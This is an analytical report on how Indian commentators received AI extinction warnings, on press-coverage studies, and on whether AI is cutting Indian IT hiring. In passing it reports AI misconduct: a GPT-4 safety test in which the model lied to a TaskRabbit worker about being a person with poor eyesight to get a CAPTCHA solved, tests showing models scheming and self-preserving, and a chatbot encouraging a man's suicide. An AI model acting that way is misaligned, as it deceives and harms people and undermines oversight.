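### Does talk of extinction distract?

Extinction talk distracts from present harms only if it diverts something from them, such as officials' time, research money or press coverage. Telangana cancelled the ration cards years before the extinction warnings of 2023, so enthusiasm for technology and the wish to save money are much better explanations for the neglect there. Extinction talk could still distract officials in future, for example if the IndiaAI Safety Institute spent its budget on frontier models and ignored welfare software, though the government could pay for work on both.

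The critics and people worried about frontier risk want some of the same things. Amnesty International calls for independent oversight and for testing before and during use. It also says governments shouldn't deploy a system if they can't prevent serious harm. People worried about frontier risk ask much the same of AI companies, and both groups depend on developers to give outsiders access to their systems.

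People worried about frontier risk expect AI to become more dangerous as models become more capable, but the ration card and voter roll cases show that crude software can also do great damage. Aggarwal and colleagues propose that a hazard counts as an AI safety risk if a new version of the system could reduce it. A better version might have told the two Syed Alis apart, but it would not have made officials accept Bee's evidence. Testing the software alone would miss that failure, so a welfare audit also has to examine how the office handles complaints.

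They also weigh uncertainty differently. Aggarwal and colleagues define risk as likelihood multiplied by severity, but admit that nobody can estimate the likelihood of many AI harms. Someone who believes there is even a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe that kills millions will rank it near the top, while someone who regards that 1 per cent as a guess will give priority to harm that has already happened, such as people losing their food.

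The disagreement over the role of the state may be the hardest to settle. People who fear frontier models often want governments to have more power over AI, including access to companies' systems. Many Indian critics see the government as a main source of the harm, and would want its own use of AI limited before it gained new powers over anyone else's.

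## How Indian business leaders, technologists and the press received the extinction warnings

The extinction warnings became news in India in 2023, when two American organisations published short statements about advanced AI. A few prominent Indians took up the warnings at once. Others dismissed them, sometimes by arguing that the danger was unreal but more often by saying that India had more important things to think about.

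### The statements of March and May 2023

In March 2023 the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. By 29 March more than 1,100 people had signed it, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak (Kahn 2023, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*). The total later passed 30,000.

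The second statement, only 22 words long, came on 30 May from the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco. It said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and compared the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). They included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who had just left Google to speak freely about its risks. Unlike the March letter, which asked labs to make a specific sacrifice, the May statement committed its signatories to nothing in particular. This probably helps explain why the heads of leading AI companies were willing to sign it.

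The Wire's *Tech Experts and Insiders Call For Pause on Development of AI Tools*, datelined New Delhi, reported the March letter and filed it under economy and technology. A week later, South First's opinion piece *ChatGPT and the pause before the storm* (2023) urged the Indian government to regulate before an AI arms race got out of control.

Most of the Indian news reports on the May statement came from agencies or foreign newspapers. OrissaPOST's *Top AI experts, CEOs issue 22-word warning against ‘risk of extinction’* (2023) was an IANS agency report in the science and technology section. Metro Vaartha's *Artificial intelligence threatens extinction experts say in new warning* had a London dateline, and The Telegraph in Kolkata apparently reprinted Roose's article from the New York Times. NDTV made its own three-and-a-half-minute video explainer, *AI Poses "Risk Of Extinction" Just Like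 Nuclear Weapons* (2023). Pagad's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns of 'risk of extinction from AI'* (2023), on the opinion site DailyO, included the views of critics who suspected hype.

The comment pieces were mostly sceptical. In The Hindu's *If we’re going to label AI an ‘extinction risk’* (2023), a professor of AI supported reducing any risk but complained that such a vague statement was bound to cause alarm. A writer for The Wire Science thought people should be concerned, "but not for the reasons the signatories imagine". DT Next's *The true threat of Artificial Intelligence* seems to be a reprinted American article, because it discusses Congress and the Biden administration.

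These eight items on the May statement are not a representative sample, but only NDTV and DailyO clearly produced their own. Indian readers therefore got both the warning and much of the rebuttal from abroad.

### What larger studies of the press found

Two systematic studies give a broader picture. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers English-language articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o to summarise the harms in each article and sort them into seven categories. The Indian sample has 1,255 articles about harms, drawn from four outlets, with about three-quarters from the Times of India and NDTV.

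The table shows the percentage of articles that mentioned each kind of risk. An article can count in more than one row.

| Kind of risk | India | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use, such as fraud and cyberattacks | 34.6 | 31.1 | 38.0 |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | 28.9 | 37.4 | 36.8 |
| Misinformation | 16.4 | 19.5 | 18.4 |
| Privacy and security | 15.9 | 14.4 | 15.4 |
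| Discrimination and toxic content | 15.5 | 20.2 | 21.2 |
| AI safety, failures and limitations | 14.8 | 20.1 | 18.9 |
| Over-reliance and loss of human agency | 8.2 | 9.2 | 10.9 |

The safety category includes AI that pursues its own goals or has dangerous capabilities. It also includes ordinary unreliability and decisions that nobody can explain, so the share of Indian articles about extinction must be well below 14.8 per cent.

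The Indian press gave safety almost as much emphasis as the British and American press did. Safety made up 11 per cent of all the risks mentioned in Indian articles, compared with 12 per cent in Britain and 13 per cent in the United States. The Indian press looks much less interested in safety than the American press partly because its articles mentioned fewer kinds of risk each, about 1.3 on average compared with 1.5 in America and 1.6 in Britain. Indian outlets also had the lowest share of articles on discrimination among the six countries, so they were not neglecting extinction in favour of the concerns of rights groups.

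*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), a study by the same researchers covering 27 countries, treats existential risk as a separate category. Existential risk appeared in 7.2 per cent of the 16,312 articles that reported harms, while economic risks appeared in about 25 per cent. More of the articles collected came from India than from any country except the United States, but these percentages are worldwide and the Indian figures could differ.

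That figure may also be a little high. In a test against the researchers' labels, GPT-4o found 95 per cent of the existential risks, but a quarter of the items it put in that category belonged elsewhere. The researchers' published instructions to the model defined existential threats as unequal access to AI, apparently through a copying error. The model seems to have classified items by the category's name rather than by this definition.

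Both studies cover only English articles that were free to read, so they leave out the Hindi, Tamil and Bengali press and much of the business press. Their coverage ends in October 2024. A blog, AI Foundry (2025), later scored AI headlines in five national dailies as good or bad news. Its bad news category included job losses, fraud, and data centres' use of water and electricity. These categories reflect the blogger's priorities more than the newspapers' coverage, but those priorities are common in India.

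The press also relies heavily on executives for comment. The media monitoring firm Carma found that chief executives were the most visible commentators on AI in 37 countries and territories in 2025, and the most consistently positive, according to Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious*.

### An Indian letter with several headlines

On 3 April 2023, within a week of the first reports of the pause letter, three well-connected Indians released their own letter. Rajiv Kumar was a former vice-chairman of NITI Aayog, Sridhar Vembu ran the software company Zoho, and Sharad Sharma had co-founded the technology think tank iSPIRT. *India and AI* (Kumar, Vembu and Sharma, 2023) warned of "potentially catastrophic" consequences for humanity and said that every country, including India, had to answer "this existential question".

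Some Indians who supported the warnings worried that new AI systems could use tools, act, observe the results and change their behaviour, while developers could not explain the abilities that emerged. They argued that countries had agreed to stop dangerous technologies before, citing nuclear weapons and cloning. The nuclear example is awkward for Indians because India has never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considers unfair. The treaty therefore also shows how hard it is to get every country to accept a limit.

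The three men thought AI could help India "pole-vault" over slower paths to growth, though it might also put millions of jobs at risk almost overnight. They wanted the country to use the six months to draw up its own plan for AI, but did not ask Indian developers to stop work. Their online petition attracted 749 supporters.

News outlets emphasised very different parts of the letter. Metro Vaartha headlined its report *Eminent faces warn of catastrophic consequences of AI for humanity*. ThePrint filed the letter under economy and presented it as a call for a development blueprint. Inc42's *AI Could Be Potentially Catastrophic, Need Regulation To Tame It* included Vembu's demand for openness so that nobody could monopolise the technology. Outlook Business' *AI Can Pose A Threat To Programmers* (2023) led with Vembu's remark at a press event in Tenkasi that programmers would be the first to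 lose their jobs. All four reports were fair, but the last did not mention that the letter was about the fate of humanity.

In August 2023 the Campaign for AI Safety (2023), an advocacy group, cited the pause letter in a submission to India's telecom regulator and argued that developers of novel systems should have to prove those systems are safe.

### Indians who share the worry

Sundeep Waslekar, who runs the think tank Strategic Foresight Group, came to AI from work on nuclear risk. He met Hinton in Toronto, and in January 2025 he described Hinton's fear that AI would escape human control. "It may lead to the extinction of our species," Waslekar wrote in Founding Fuel's *The Global Politics of AI* (2025). He complained that most policymakers ignore scientists' warnings because powerful countries want to dominate and the others want access to the technology.

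Waslekar discusses limiting the computing power and speed of AI systems as a possible remedy. That would need worldwide agreement, so he proposes that India, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and a few other countries form a coalition to mediate between the big powers. Its agenda would include both access to the technology and rules against existential threats. This is more realistic than asking India to restrain America and China by itself, though the coalition would still have little direct control over the companies that build the most capable models.

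The best-known Indian warning of 2026 came from Chinmay Pandya, pro vice-chancellor of the university Dev Sanskriti Vishwavidyalaya. At the New Delhi summit on 16 February, he told the news agency ANI that technology was moving faster than the institutions meant to govern it. He cited Hinton's view that AI is an existential threat and said, "This is our final invention. After that, humanity will not invent anything," according to New Kerala's *AI Could Be Humanity's "Final Invention," Warns Expert at India Summit* (2026).

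The phrase dates back to at least 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote that the first machine more intelligent than people would be the last invention they needed to make, because it could design everything afterwards, including better machines. He added that this would hold only if the machine was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

Pandya's two examples were much smaller in scale. One was a Belgian man who killed himself in 2023 after a chatbot encouraged him to. In the other, an AI system tried to get a worker on the odd-jobs website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep machines out. When the worker asked whether it was an AI, it claimed to be a person with poor eyesight. The second case came from a safety test of GPT-4, so it shows that a model could deceive someone to complete a task, but it is little evidence of how often that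 happens in ordinary use. Neither example shows how AI could end humanity, but both support Pandya's more modest point that AI can manipulate people and that regulators need to understand it. He based his appeal on human values, above all trust, and asked for laws, digital literacy and cross-border governance.

Chiranjib Sen of BML Munjal University raised the worry in an essay on economic policy, *Artificial Intelligence and India's Industrial Strategy*, which The India Forum published on 29 April 2026. The essay calls superintelligent models the biggest threat from AI and says companies are creating them without enough regard for safety. It calls unemployment the most immediate threat.

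Sen wants the state to influence how fast companies adopt AI, so that displaced workers have time to find other jobs. He favours voluntary codes for minor harms and binding rules for products that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or rights. MeitY would certify that those products are safe. Certification could keep a dangerous product off the Indian market but could not stop a foreign lab from building a dangerous model, so he also proposes an international institution that includes China, the United States and India. He suggests that India use its presidency of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, to promote the institution.

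Sen accepts the danger of superintelligence largely on the authority of Hinton and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, and most of his essay concerns jobs, data and market power. It offers little to change the mind of a reader who doubts these experts about extinction. It is still useful because it shows that someone can worry about extinction and also want India to gain as much as possible from AI.

Some Indian researchers work on these questions. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, who helped write the frugal AI proposal, has been India's member of the expert advisory panel for the International AI Safety Report. The report, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews the evidence on risks from general-purpose AI, including loss of control. Ravindran's role does not mean that he endorses the extinction warnings, since the report also sets out where experts disagree. The frugal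 AI proposal treats frontier risk as serious but relies on other countries' defences instead of making it a national priority.

The organised movement to pause AI appears to be small in India. In August 2026 the IIT Madras magazine Shaastra published *Pause before you leap*, a sympathetic feature on the movement, but the campaigners it quoted were all based abroad. The Indian protests it mentioned, in Mumbai and Visakhapatnam, were about the water and power that new data centres would use.

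### What the sceptics say

Prime Minister Modi briefly answered the warnings at the Paris summit in February 2025. He acknowledged that some people worry about machines becoming more intelligent than humans, but said that only humans hold the key to their shared future. This is a weak reply, because the people who signed the warnings fear that humans might lose control of that future.

Nandan Nilekani is probably the most influential Indian sceptic, although he criticises AI hype in general rather than the extinction warnings specifically. He has called the hype "unprecedented" and asked for a reality check (Entrepreneur India's *The hype levels are unprecedented… we need a reality check on AI*). In August 2025 he also rejected the idea that AI will take so many jobs that governments must pay everyone a basic income, calling it "a dystopian idea", and said AI should amplify human potential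 (Business Today's *AI's power imbalance*, 2025).

Nilekani's approach to risk comes partly from Aadhaar. TIME asked him about reports that Aadhaar records had leaked and that people had starved after losing their rations in the switch to the system (*Nandan Nilekani*, 2024). He declined to comment on the reports and said Aadhaar had benefited over a billion Indians. Weighing harms against benefits like this can be reasonable when a government can correct its mistakes, as India's did when it introduced a version of the card that hides part of the number. Experience with Aadhaar is a poor guide to the risk of extinction, because nobody could correct a mistake that killed everyone.

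Among Indian-born technologists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the fullest case against the extinction warnings. Sen lists their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024) among his references, even though they disagree with him about superintelligence. They think people misusing AI are a more pressing concern than AI escaping control, and that the best protection is to strengthen whatever those people would attack.

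The sceptics make four arguments, often mixed together: that extinction is implausible, that it is too far off to matter now, that the warnings help the companies that issue them, and that only rich countries are in a position to worry about it. These need separate answers, because the first two are about the danger and the others are about the people who warn of it.

### Is extinction implausible?

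The professor writing in The Hindu made a good point that the May statement did not explain how AI would kill everyone, so readers could not judge how likely that was or what to do about it. A government that wants to prevent it might guard power stations, restrict biology laboratories or inspect AI companies, and the 22-word statement gave no basis for choosing among them.

People who think extinction is implausible often have in mind that several things would all have to go wrong. Companies would have to build a system much more capable than people, it would have to pursue harmful goals, it would have to escape control, and all attempts to stop it would have to fail. Someone who gives each step a one-in-five chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, should put the chance of disaster at about 0.2 per cent. If each step has a one-in-two chance, the figure is about 6 per cent. A fairly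 modest disagreement about each step therefore produces a roughly forty-fold difference in the result, and nobody has enough evidence to say which estimates are right.

The best reply is that researchers have begun to see some of the early steps in tests. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in the United States, pointed to early evidence of models that scheme, misrepresent things and, in controlled conditions, show signs of self-preservation (Singh and Cuéllar, *From Bletchley Park to Delhi and What Comes Next*, Carnegie India podcast, April 2026). He thinks people still don't take loss of control seriously enough. He doesn't want AI development to slow down, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate.

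This evidence shows that AI systems don't always do what people tell them, but not that a system could defeat every attempt to stop it. The extinction warnings depend on that second claim, which sceptics find hardest to believe.

### Is it too far off?

In 2018, NITI Aayog expressed doubt that AI would surpass human intelligence, adding "if it ever does", and many experts would have agreed. Nilekani's experience suggests a more practical reason for doubt. He has found that getting institutions to use AI is slow and difficult, even when the technology works. If an Indian state department needs years to adopt a chatbot, such delays make it hard to imagine AI running the world soon.

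But slow adoption in Indian government offices is weak evidence of how quickly AI companies will make their models more capable. A dangerous model might first cause trouble in the company that built it, or on the internet, even if no government department had adopted it. The argument has also become weaker as AI has improved. By November 2026 AI agents had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, which few people would have predicted in 2018.

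Even a distant danger can call for early action if the remedy is slow. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after the first use of nuclear weapons. If countries started work on an AI treaty in 2027 and took as long, it would be ready in 2050. Shaastra reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, and several other researchers published a plan in July 2026 for governments and companies to delay superintelligence until 2040. They evidently expect it earlier if nobody intervenes. They may be wrong, but a sceptic would need to be confident of a much later date to conclude that countries can safely wait.

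### Do the warnings serve the leading companies?

Indians had a particular reason to suspect Altman's motives. He signed the extinction statement eight days before he made his "totally hopeless" remark in New Delhi about small start-ups. Listeners could easily conclude that he thought AI was immensely powerful and best left to his own company. Strict safety rules could also favour large companies, which can afford lawyers and tests that start-ups cannot. Vembu had a similar worry about monopoly, although he also signed a letter that took the danger seriously.

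Self-interest is a poor explanation for why many of the others signed. Hinton no longer worked for an AI company, and most of the people who signed the pause letter did not run one. The pause would have applied only to systems more powerful than GPT-4, which Indian start-ups were unlikely to build. It might have helped OpenAI by keeping its closest rivals from overtaking it, but it would also have stopped OpenAI from training a successor to GPT-4.

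Cuéllar argued on the podcast that AI companies accepted voluntary safety commitments partly because people adopt a technology faster when they trust it. This commercial motive is a reason to check whether companies keep their promises, but it is not evidence about whether the danger is real.

Sen accuses the industry of using a different fear. He says AI's promoters tell people to adopt it immediately or be declared incompetent. In India, that message is probably more useful to the companies than talk of extinction because it sells products now.

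A practical way to deal with suspicion about motives is to look at who would gain from each proposed rule. Requiring only the largest developers to undergo outside tests would burden the companies that issue the warnings, while requiring every developer to buy a costly licence would favour them. Indian policymakers could support the first rule and oppose the second without deciding whether Altman was sincere.

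### Is it a rich country's worry?

Many Indians feel that extinction is a concern for people who already have good hospitals and secure jobs. This argument is strong as a point about priorities, because officials have limited time and families who lost their rations to a faulty computer match need help now. Rights groups add that talk of extinction distracts from such harms.

In *AI: The double-edged sword*, an opinion piece published in the Goa newspaper the Navhind Times during the February 2026 summit, Disha K. Daniel (2026) considered why Indian and American attitudes differ. Daniel wrote that "tone often reflects position". In Daniel's view, Americans think more about long-term risk because they live close to the laboratories that build the most powerful systems, while India's public debate is more optimistic and is about inclusion and growth because the country is closer to the problems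 of putting AI to use.

Where people live may explain why they worry, but it doesn't show whether the worry is justified, and Daniel does not conclude that the Americans are wrong or that the Indians are naive. She also points out that India's position is changing, and that it will face the same questions about control if it succeeds in building its own powerful models. She wants universities to start on these questions now by bringing computer scientists together with philosophers, economists and others, who would also consider consciousness, dignity and what it means to remain human. Sarvam's plan for a model with more than a trillion parameters makes her argument more pressing, although that model may still be far from the frontier.

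Another reply concerns jobs, a major worry in India. Matilda da Rui of PauseAI, a campaign group with chapters in 15 countries, told Shaastra that people who lose their economic role to AI may lose their political influence too. Governments generally need workers for taxes and public services, which gives workers some power over them. If AI did most of the work, that power would shrink, even if nobody planned it and no machine attacked anyone. This would matter at least as much in India as in a rich country, because India has many young people looking for work and less money to support them.

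The rich-country argument therefore gives India good reason to spend most of its AI safety budget on problems it already has, but little reason to ignore extinction altogether, since extinction would kill people in poor countries too.

### Whether the events of 2026 changed anyone's mind

Nilekani's public position has hardly changed. In August 2026 he still put applications ahead of chips and large models, according to The Free Press Journal's *India Can Become Global AI Use-Case Capital, Not Just Chip Hub* (2026). At the February summit, the danger he stressed was a public backlash against AI.

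Sen's essay most clearly reflects the developments of 2026. He writes that the technology is improving with "astounding rapidity", and he cites two essays from that year about how powerful AI is becoming, one of them by Amodei. He doesn't say what he believed before, so the essay doesn't show that he changed his mind. The warnings from Waslekar and in the 2023 letter came well before the 2026 models, and Pandya's two examples both date from 2023.

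Other Indian leaders, notably Rajesh Nambiar of Nasscom, became more worried during the year, but about jobs for graduates rather than extinction. Narayana Murthy's warning in December was also about jobs. Officials worried about access and cyberattacks because of Anthropic's restricted Mythos model, but these concerns did not depend on any view about extinction.

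## Whether AI is already reducing Indian IT employment

AI is probably already holding down hiring at Indian IT firms, but it hasn't yet caused a clear fall in the number of people they employ. AI's effect is hard to isolate because hiring weakened before AI tools could do much of the work unaided, and slow client spending would have hurt hiring anyway.

### Headcounts at the largest firms

The table covers July to September 2026, except for the freshers row, which covers April to September. Attrition is the share of staff who left over the previous year, and revenue growth is the change from the previous quarter, excluding currency movements.

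| | TCS | Infosys | HCLTech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees on 30 September | 598,056 | 332,542 | 230,339 |
| Change in the quarter | +4,258 | +4,480 | +6,450 |
| Freshers who joined | about 24,000 | 8,000 | 7,192 |
| Attrition | 13.3% | 12.7% | 12.8% |
| Revenue growth | 0.5% | 1.2% | 2.3% |

The staff figures for TCS come from Dhruvaraj's *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers* (2026), whose headline misprints the increase. The Infosys staff figures come from EconoTimes' *Infosys Adds 4,480 Employees as IT Services Attrition Falls to 12.7%* (2026), and the HCLTech staff figures come from IANS's *HCLTech adds 6,450 employees in Q2, highest quarterly hiring in 16 quarters* (2026). The revenue growth figures come from EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026).

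Wipro did worse, with flat revenue, according to EconoTimes, and a sharp drop in headcount, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). The Infosys fresher count comes from the same Business Standard article. By October Wipro had hired only 1,000 graduates from engineering colleges, though it planned to match or exceed last year's 7,500 by March.

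Together with Tech Mahindra, these firms added 16,055 people between April and September 2026, compared with 3,097 in the same months of 2025. TCS accounted for 84 per cent of the increase, and the 2025 figure was low mainly because TCS was laying people off. Without those layoffs, the five firms would have added between 15,000 and 23,000 people in the 2025 period, depending on whose count of the layoffs is right. Net hiring in 2026 was about the same as that or lower.

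A single quarter's figures can also mislead. Webindia123's *HCLTech's workforce declines by 3,292 in the April-June quarter* (2026) reported that the company's headcount fell while its profit rose. In August, Semafor's *India’s IT sector downsizes amid AI disruption* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that several large employers had cut their staff by as much as 6 per cent that year. TCS can't have been one of them, because it was growing, and HCLTech's staff had fallen by only about 1 per cent since December. Two months later, HCLTech announced its largest quarterly staff increase in four years and a record headcount. Some of the increase was probably seasonal, since 6,136 of the new staff were freshers.

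The staffing firm Xpheno found that employment fell 3 per cent in 2026, according to an October 2026 report in the Malayalam newspaper Mathrubhumi. Xpheno's figure seems to cover only IT and engineering staff, whereas the companies' figures cover all their employees, so both could be right.

### Freshers and experienced staff

TCS, HCLTech and Infosys are clearly still hiring beginners, so their figures only partly fit the usual fear that AI will hurt beginners most. TCS took on about 24,000 freshers in six months but grew by only 13,537 people, which implies a net loss of about 10,500 experienced employees. The equivalent losses were about 4,000 at HCLTech and roughly 3,500 at Infosys. To some extent this is normal, because firms with many junior staff and fewer senior staff always replace some departing mid-level employees with cheaper graduates.

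India's largest IT firms hire few graduates compared with the number who want jobs. TCS expects to hire 25,000 new graduates this financial year, Infosys 20,000 and Wipro at least 7,500. India produces 1.5 million computer science graduates a year, of whom 42.6 per cent are ready for a job, according to The Decoder's *India's 1.5 million annual IT graduates face an industry that's moving on*. Together, the three firms would hire about one in twelve of the job-ready graduates. The Economist found in August that the industry was surviving AI while many graduates fared worse, and CNA reported in October that the biggest firms were hiring far fewer graduates than before.

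Falling attrition makes this worse for graduates. Infosys's attrition rate fell from 14.3 to 12.7 per cent in a year, which means about 5,300 fewer vacancies on a staff of about 332,000. People are less likely to resign when other firms aren't hiring, so when one firm hires cautiously, fewer jobs open up at others. This can happen without AI, although AI may be one reason for the caution.

### The TCS layoffs of 2025

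In July 2025 TCS announced that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, or 2 per cent of its workforce, mostly among middle and senior managers. The Decoder gives the same number, but Business Standard puts the layoffs at nearly 20,000. The higher figure may include people who resigned or were not replaced.

The chief executive, K. Krithivasan, said the cause was a mismatch of skills and difficulty in placing some employees on projects, and denied that it was productivity gains from AI. TCS had a commercial reason to deny this, since a client who hears that AI has made engineers 20 per cent more productive will ask for a lower price. AI can also cause a skills mismatch. If clients replace manual testing with AI tools, a manager of manual testers will have the wrong skills, and the company can truthfully blame a mismatch.

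The TCS job cuts are weak evidence that AI is replacing junior engineers, because they fell mostly on senior people. They more likely reflect a wish for fewer layers of management and cheaper staff. TCS has since hired ahead of demand for newer technical skills, and its headcount has risen for three quarters in a row.

### What managers report

The most useful Indian survey is in Mishra, Kedia and colleagues' *AI and Jobs* (2026), from the Delhi think tank ICRIER. Between November 2025 and January 2026, interviewers questioned 651 managers at IT firms in ten cities. When asked whether AI had changed the number of workers they hired, 65 per cent said they were hiring fewer and 24 per cent said more.

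A second question asked how employment had changed over the previous two years at each level of seniority.

| Level | Fewer staff | About the same | More staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | 55% | 10% | 35% |
| Middle | 25% | 33% | 42% |
| Senior | 14% | 82% | 4% |

This is good evidence that entry-level jobs have been hit hardest across the industry, but the second question did not ask managers why. About half of the survey's respondents worked at firms with 500 employees or fewer, and each of their answers counted as much as one from a company with hundreds of thousands of staff. That may be why the survey results are worse for beginners than TCS's intake figures are. Since managers gave only the direction of change, the survey can't be used to estimate how many jobs AI has eliminated.

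Mishra and colleagues conclude that AI mostly helps technical workers and does not replace them, mainly because demand has risen most in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software developers and statisticians. They acknowledge that companies may instead be applying AI first where demand is already growing. The occupational categories are also broad, so demand for software developers as a whole can rise while demand for entry-level developers falls. When managers named skills in decline, entry-level programming came third, after clerical work and manual testing.

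Their productivity figures can also be read in two ways. Managers identified 1,928 divisions that AI had affected most. In 38 per cent, the team had shrunk and output had risen, while in 11 per cent the reverse was true. Mishra and colleagues treat this as a sign that AI adds to what workers can do. But one would also expect teams to shrink and output to rise if AI were replacing people. Whether the workers gain depends on how much extra software clients buy.

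OpenAI supported the study and helped conceive it, and has an interest in reassuring conclusions. This makes the finding that most firms hire less because of AI more credible. The prediction that AI will eventually create more jobs than it destroys is based largely on earlier technologies, such as steam and electricity, rather than on the survey.

Official and company data used in the same study show no sign of a collapse, but they end before most of the AI agents that worry the industry appeared. Employment in computer programming and consultancy grew from 3.8 million in 2021–22 to 5.2 million in 2023–24, according to the government's household labour survey, although the number of IT managers and technicians fell. Among about 750 IT companies, wages rose from 37 per cent of revenue in 2020–21 to 49 per cent in 2023–24, and stayed there the next year. If AI had been replacing workers on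 a large scale, that share should have fallen.

### The IIT Madras white paper

In October 2026 the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras published a white paper, *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India*, which helps explain why the evidence seems to conflict. It separates four levels at which AI can affect work: the task, the job, the occupation and the labour market (IANS's *IIT Madras White Paper on AI and jobs* (2026)).

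At a help desk where ten people answer requests from a client's staff, for example, AI can completely take over the task of resetting passwords. Each person's job also includes calming angry callers and diagnosing odd faults, so the job may survive in a changed form. If AI saves half of everyone's time, the firm might keep five people or give all ten harder work. The occupation of support technician will shrink only if many firms cut staff. The effect on the labour market then depends on whether the people who lose their jobs find other work, and at what pay.

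Evidence about one level is therefore weak evidence about the next. Human resources managers surveyed by Cognizant and the education company Pearson estimated that AI already handles 37 per cent of entry-level tasks in India, according to Lagonsin's *Study* (2026). That doesn't mean that 37 per cent of entry-level jobs have gone. Pokharna's *AI and the vanishing first job* (2026) puts the graduate unemployment rate at 11.2 per cent in 2025, against 3.1 per cent for all workers. Unemployment is a labour market outcome, but graduates had trouble finding work long before AI could have caused it.

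The white paper uses cases from outsourced business services, manufacturing, small businesses, sanitation, finance, law and software engineering. In some jobs AI now does most of the skilled work and a person mainly checks it, while in others the person still leads and uses AI as a tool. Employers also have different motives, as a bank may automate to cut costs and a city to keep workers out of sewers. Some companies have had to bring people back after automation made their service worse. A count of jobs affected by AI would not distinguish between these cases.

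Webindia123's *AI could change how young employees start their careers in India* (2026) describes a white paper in which researchers consider early-career workers especially at risk, because the routine work that AI takes over has also been their training. The researchers say this matters most in IT, outsourced business services, finance and professional services, but they don't measure how many entry-level jobs have disappeared.

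According to Deshmukh, the researchers present their categories as hypotheses for later studies to test and acknowledge that, because Indian data was scarce, they could say almost nothing about changes in the quality of work, such as pay, stress and surveillance. They also note new jobs, including some for specialists who take over cases an AI system can't resolve. No Indian survey tracks whether these are steady jobs or piecework.

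AI's effect on jobs also depends on the employer. Large companies can afford to build advanced models into their own systems, while small ones rely on narrow or subsidised tools. AI also performs worse in conversations that switch between Indian languages, so a call centre that serves Americans in English may lose jobs sooner than one whose customers switch between Tamil and English.

### Other reasons for weak hiring

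At least four other causes could reduce hiring at Indian IT firms. Each should leave a somewhat different pattern.

| Possible cause | Pattern one would expect |
|---|---|
| AI does routine work | Routine jobs shrink while specialist hiring grows; revenue grows faster than staff |
| Firms hired too many people after the pandemic | Staff numbers fall soon after the boom, then recover |
| Clients spend less | Revenue and most kinds of hiring weaken together |
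| US visa and tariff policy | More local hiring and subcontracting in America; cautious clients in trades hit by tariffs |
| Multinationals move work to their own Indian centres | IT services firms lose work and staff, but IT employment in India as a whole keeps growing |

The pandemic hiring boom explains much of the initial fall in headcount. Companies rushed to put their business online, and Indian firms recruited heavily to serve them. Infosys then shrank from about 343,000 employees in March 2023 to about 317,000 a year later, while TCS went from about 615,000 to 601,500. AI coding tools are an unlikely cause because they still needed close supervision then. Infosys has since recovered more than half of its loss. A correction that began in 2023 is a less convincing explanation for weak hiring in 2026.

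Slow client spending is now the strongest alternative to AI as an explanation for weak hiring. Mishra and colleagues report that revenue growth at listed IT companies fell from double digits during the pandemic to single digits in 2023–24 and 2024–25. HCLTech, the fastest-growing of the four firms in the latest quarter, expects revenue to grow only 2.5 to 4 per cent for the full year. Gaurav Vasu of UnearthInsights told Business Standard that headcount was still growing roughly in line with revenue. If so, firms still need about as many people per rupee of revenue as before, and weak demand is enough to explain weak hiring.

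But Vasu's comparison relies partly on his forecast of 30,000 to 40,000 extra staff this year. Over the past twelve months Infosys's headcount grew by only 551 people, or 0.2 per cent, although its revenue grew by 1.2 per cent in the last quarter alone. AI could explain this gap, but so could higher prices, fewer idle staff or more subcontractors. AI may also be weakening revenue, since clients now demand lower prices for work that takes less time. If so, weak spending and AI are not fully separate causes.

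The mix of jobs being cut and added is harder to explain by weak spending alone. Neeti Sharma, who runs the staffing firm TeamLease Digital, says companies are laying off more people than they replace among staff with five to twelve years' experience in software maintenance, manual testing and basic technical support. She says overall IT hiring has fallen by 3 per cent, while hiring for AI, cloud computing, cybersecurity and specialised engineering has grown by about 16 per cent. Clients short of money usually postpone new projects before they stop maintaining the systems they depend on, so cuts in maintenance suggest automation. But her firm earns money by supplying specialists, and demand for cloud skills was growing well before generative AI.

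Profit margins also fit this account. TCS kept its operating margin at 24 per cent in the latest quarter and Infosys at 21 per cent, partly because AI raised productivity, according to Dhruvaraj's *India’s IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures* (2026). Weak demand alone would probably leave firms with more idle staff and lower margins, unless they cut costs in other ways.

American policy seems to matter less for the total number of jobs. Business Standard reports that stricter visa rules have pushed Indian firms to hire more people locally in the United States, often part-time. But TCS's finance chief said its use of subcontractors had risen in India as well as abroad, and not only because of visa costs (Dhruvaraj). Stricter rules might even keep some jobs in India that would otherwise have moved with the worker. American tariffs apply to goods, not software services, so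 they affect these firms mainly by making retailers and manufacturers spend less. That effect is very hard to distinguish from ordinary caution about spending.

The last possibility is that jobs have moved rather than disappeared. Many multinationals run their own offices in India, called global capability centres, which do work they might once have given to TCS or Infosys. If these centres were hiring away large numbers of staff from the IT services firms, attrition at those firms should be rising. It has fallen at Infosys and barely changed at HCLTech. The centres could still be taking work from the firms without hiring their staff. Graduates who join a centre still have IT jobs, so a fall in IT services employment would overstate India's job losses.

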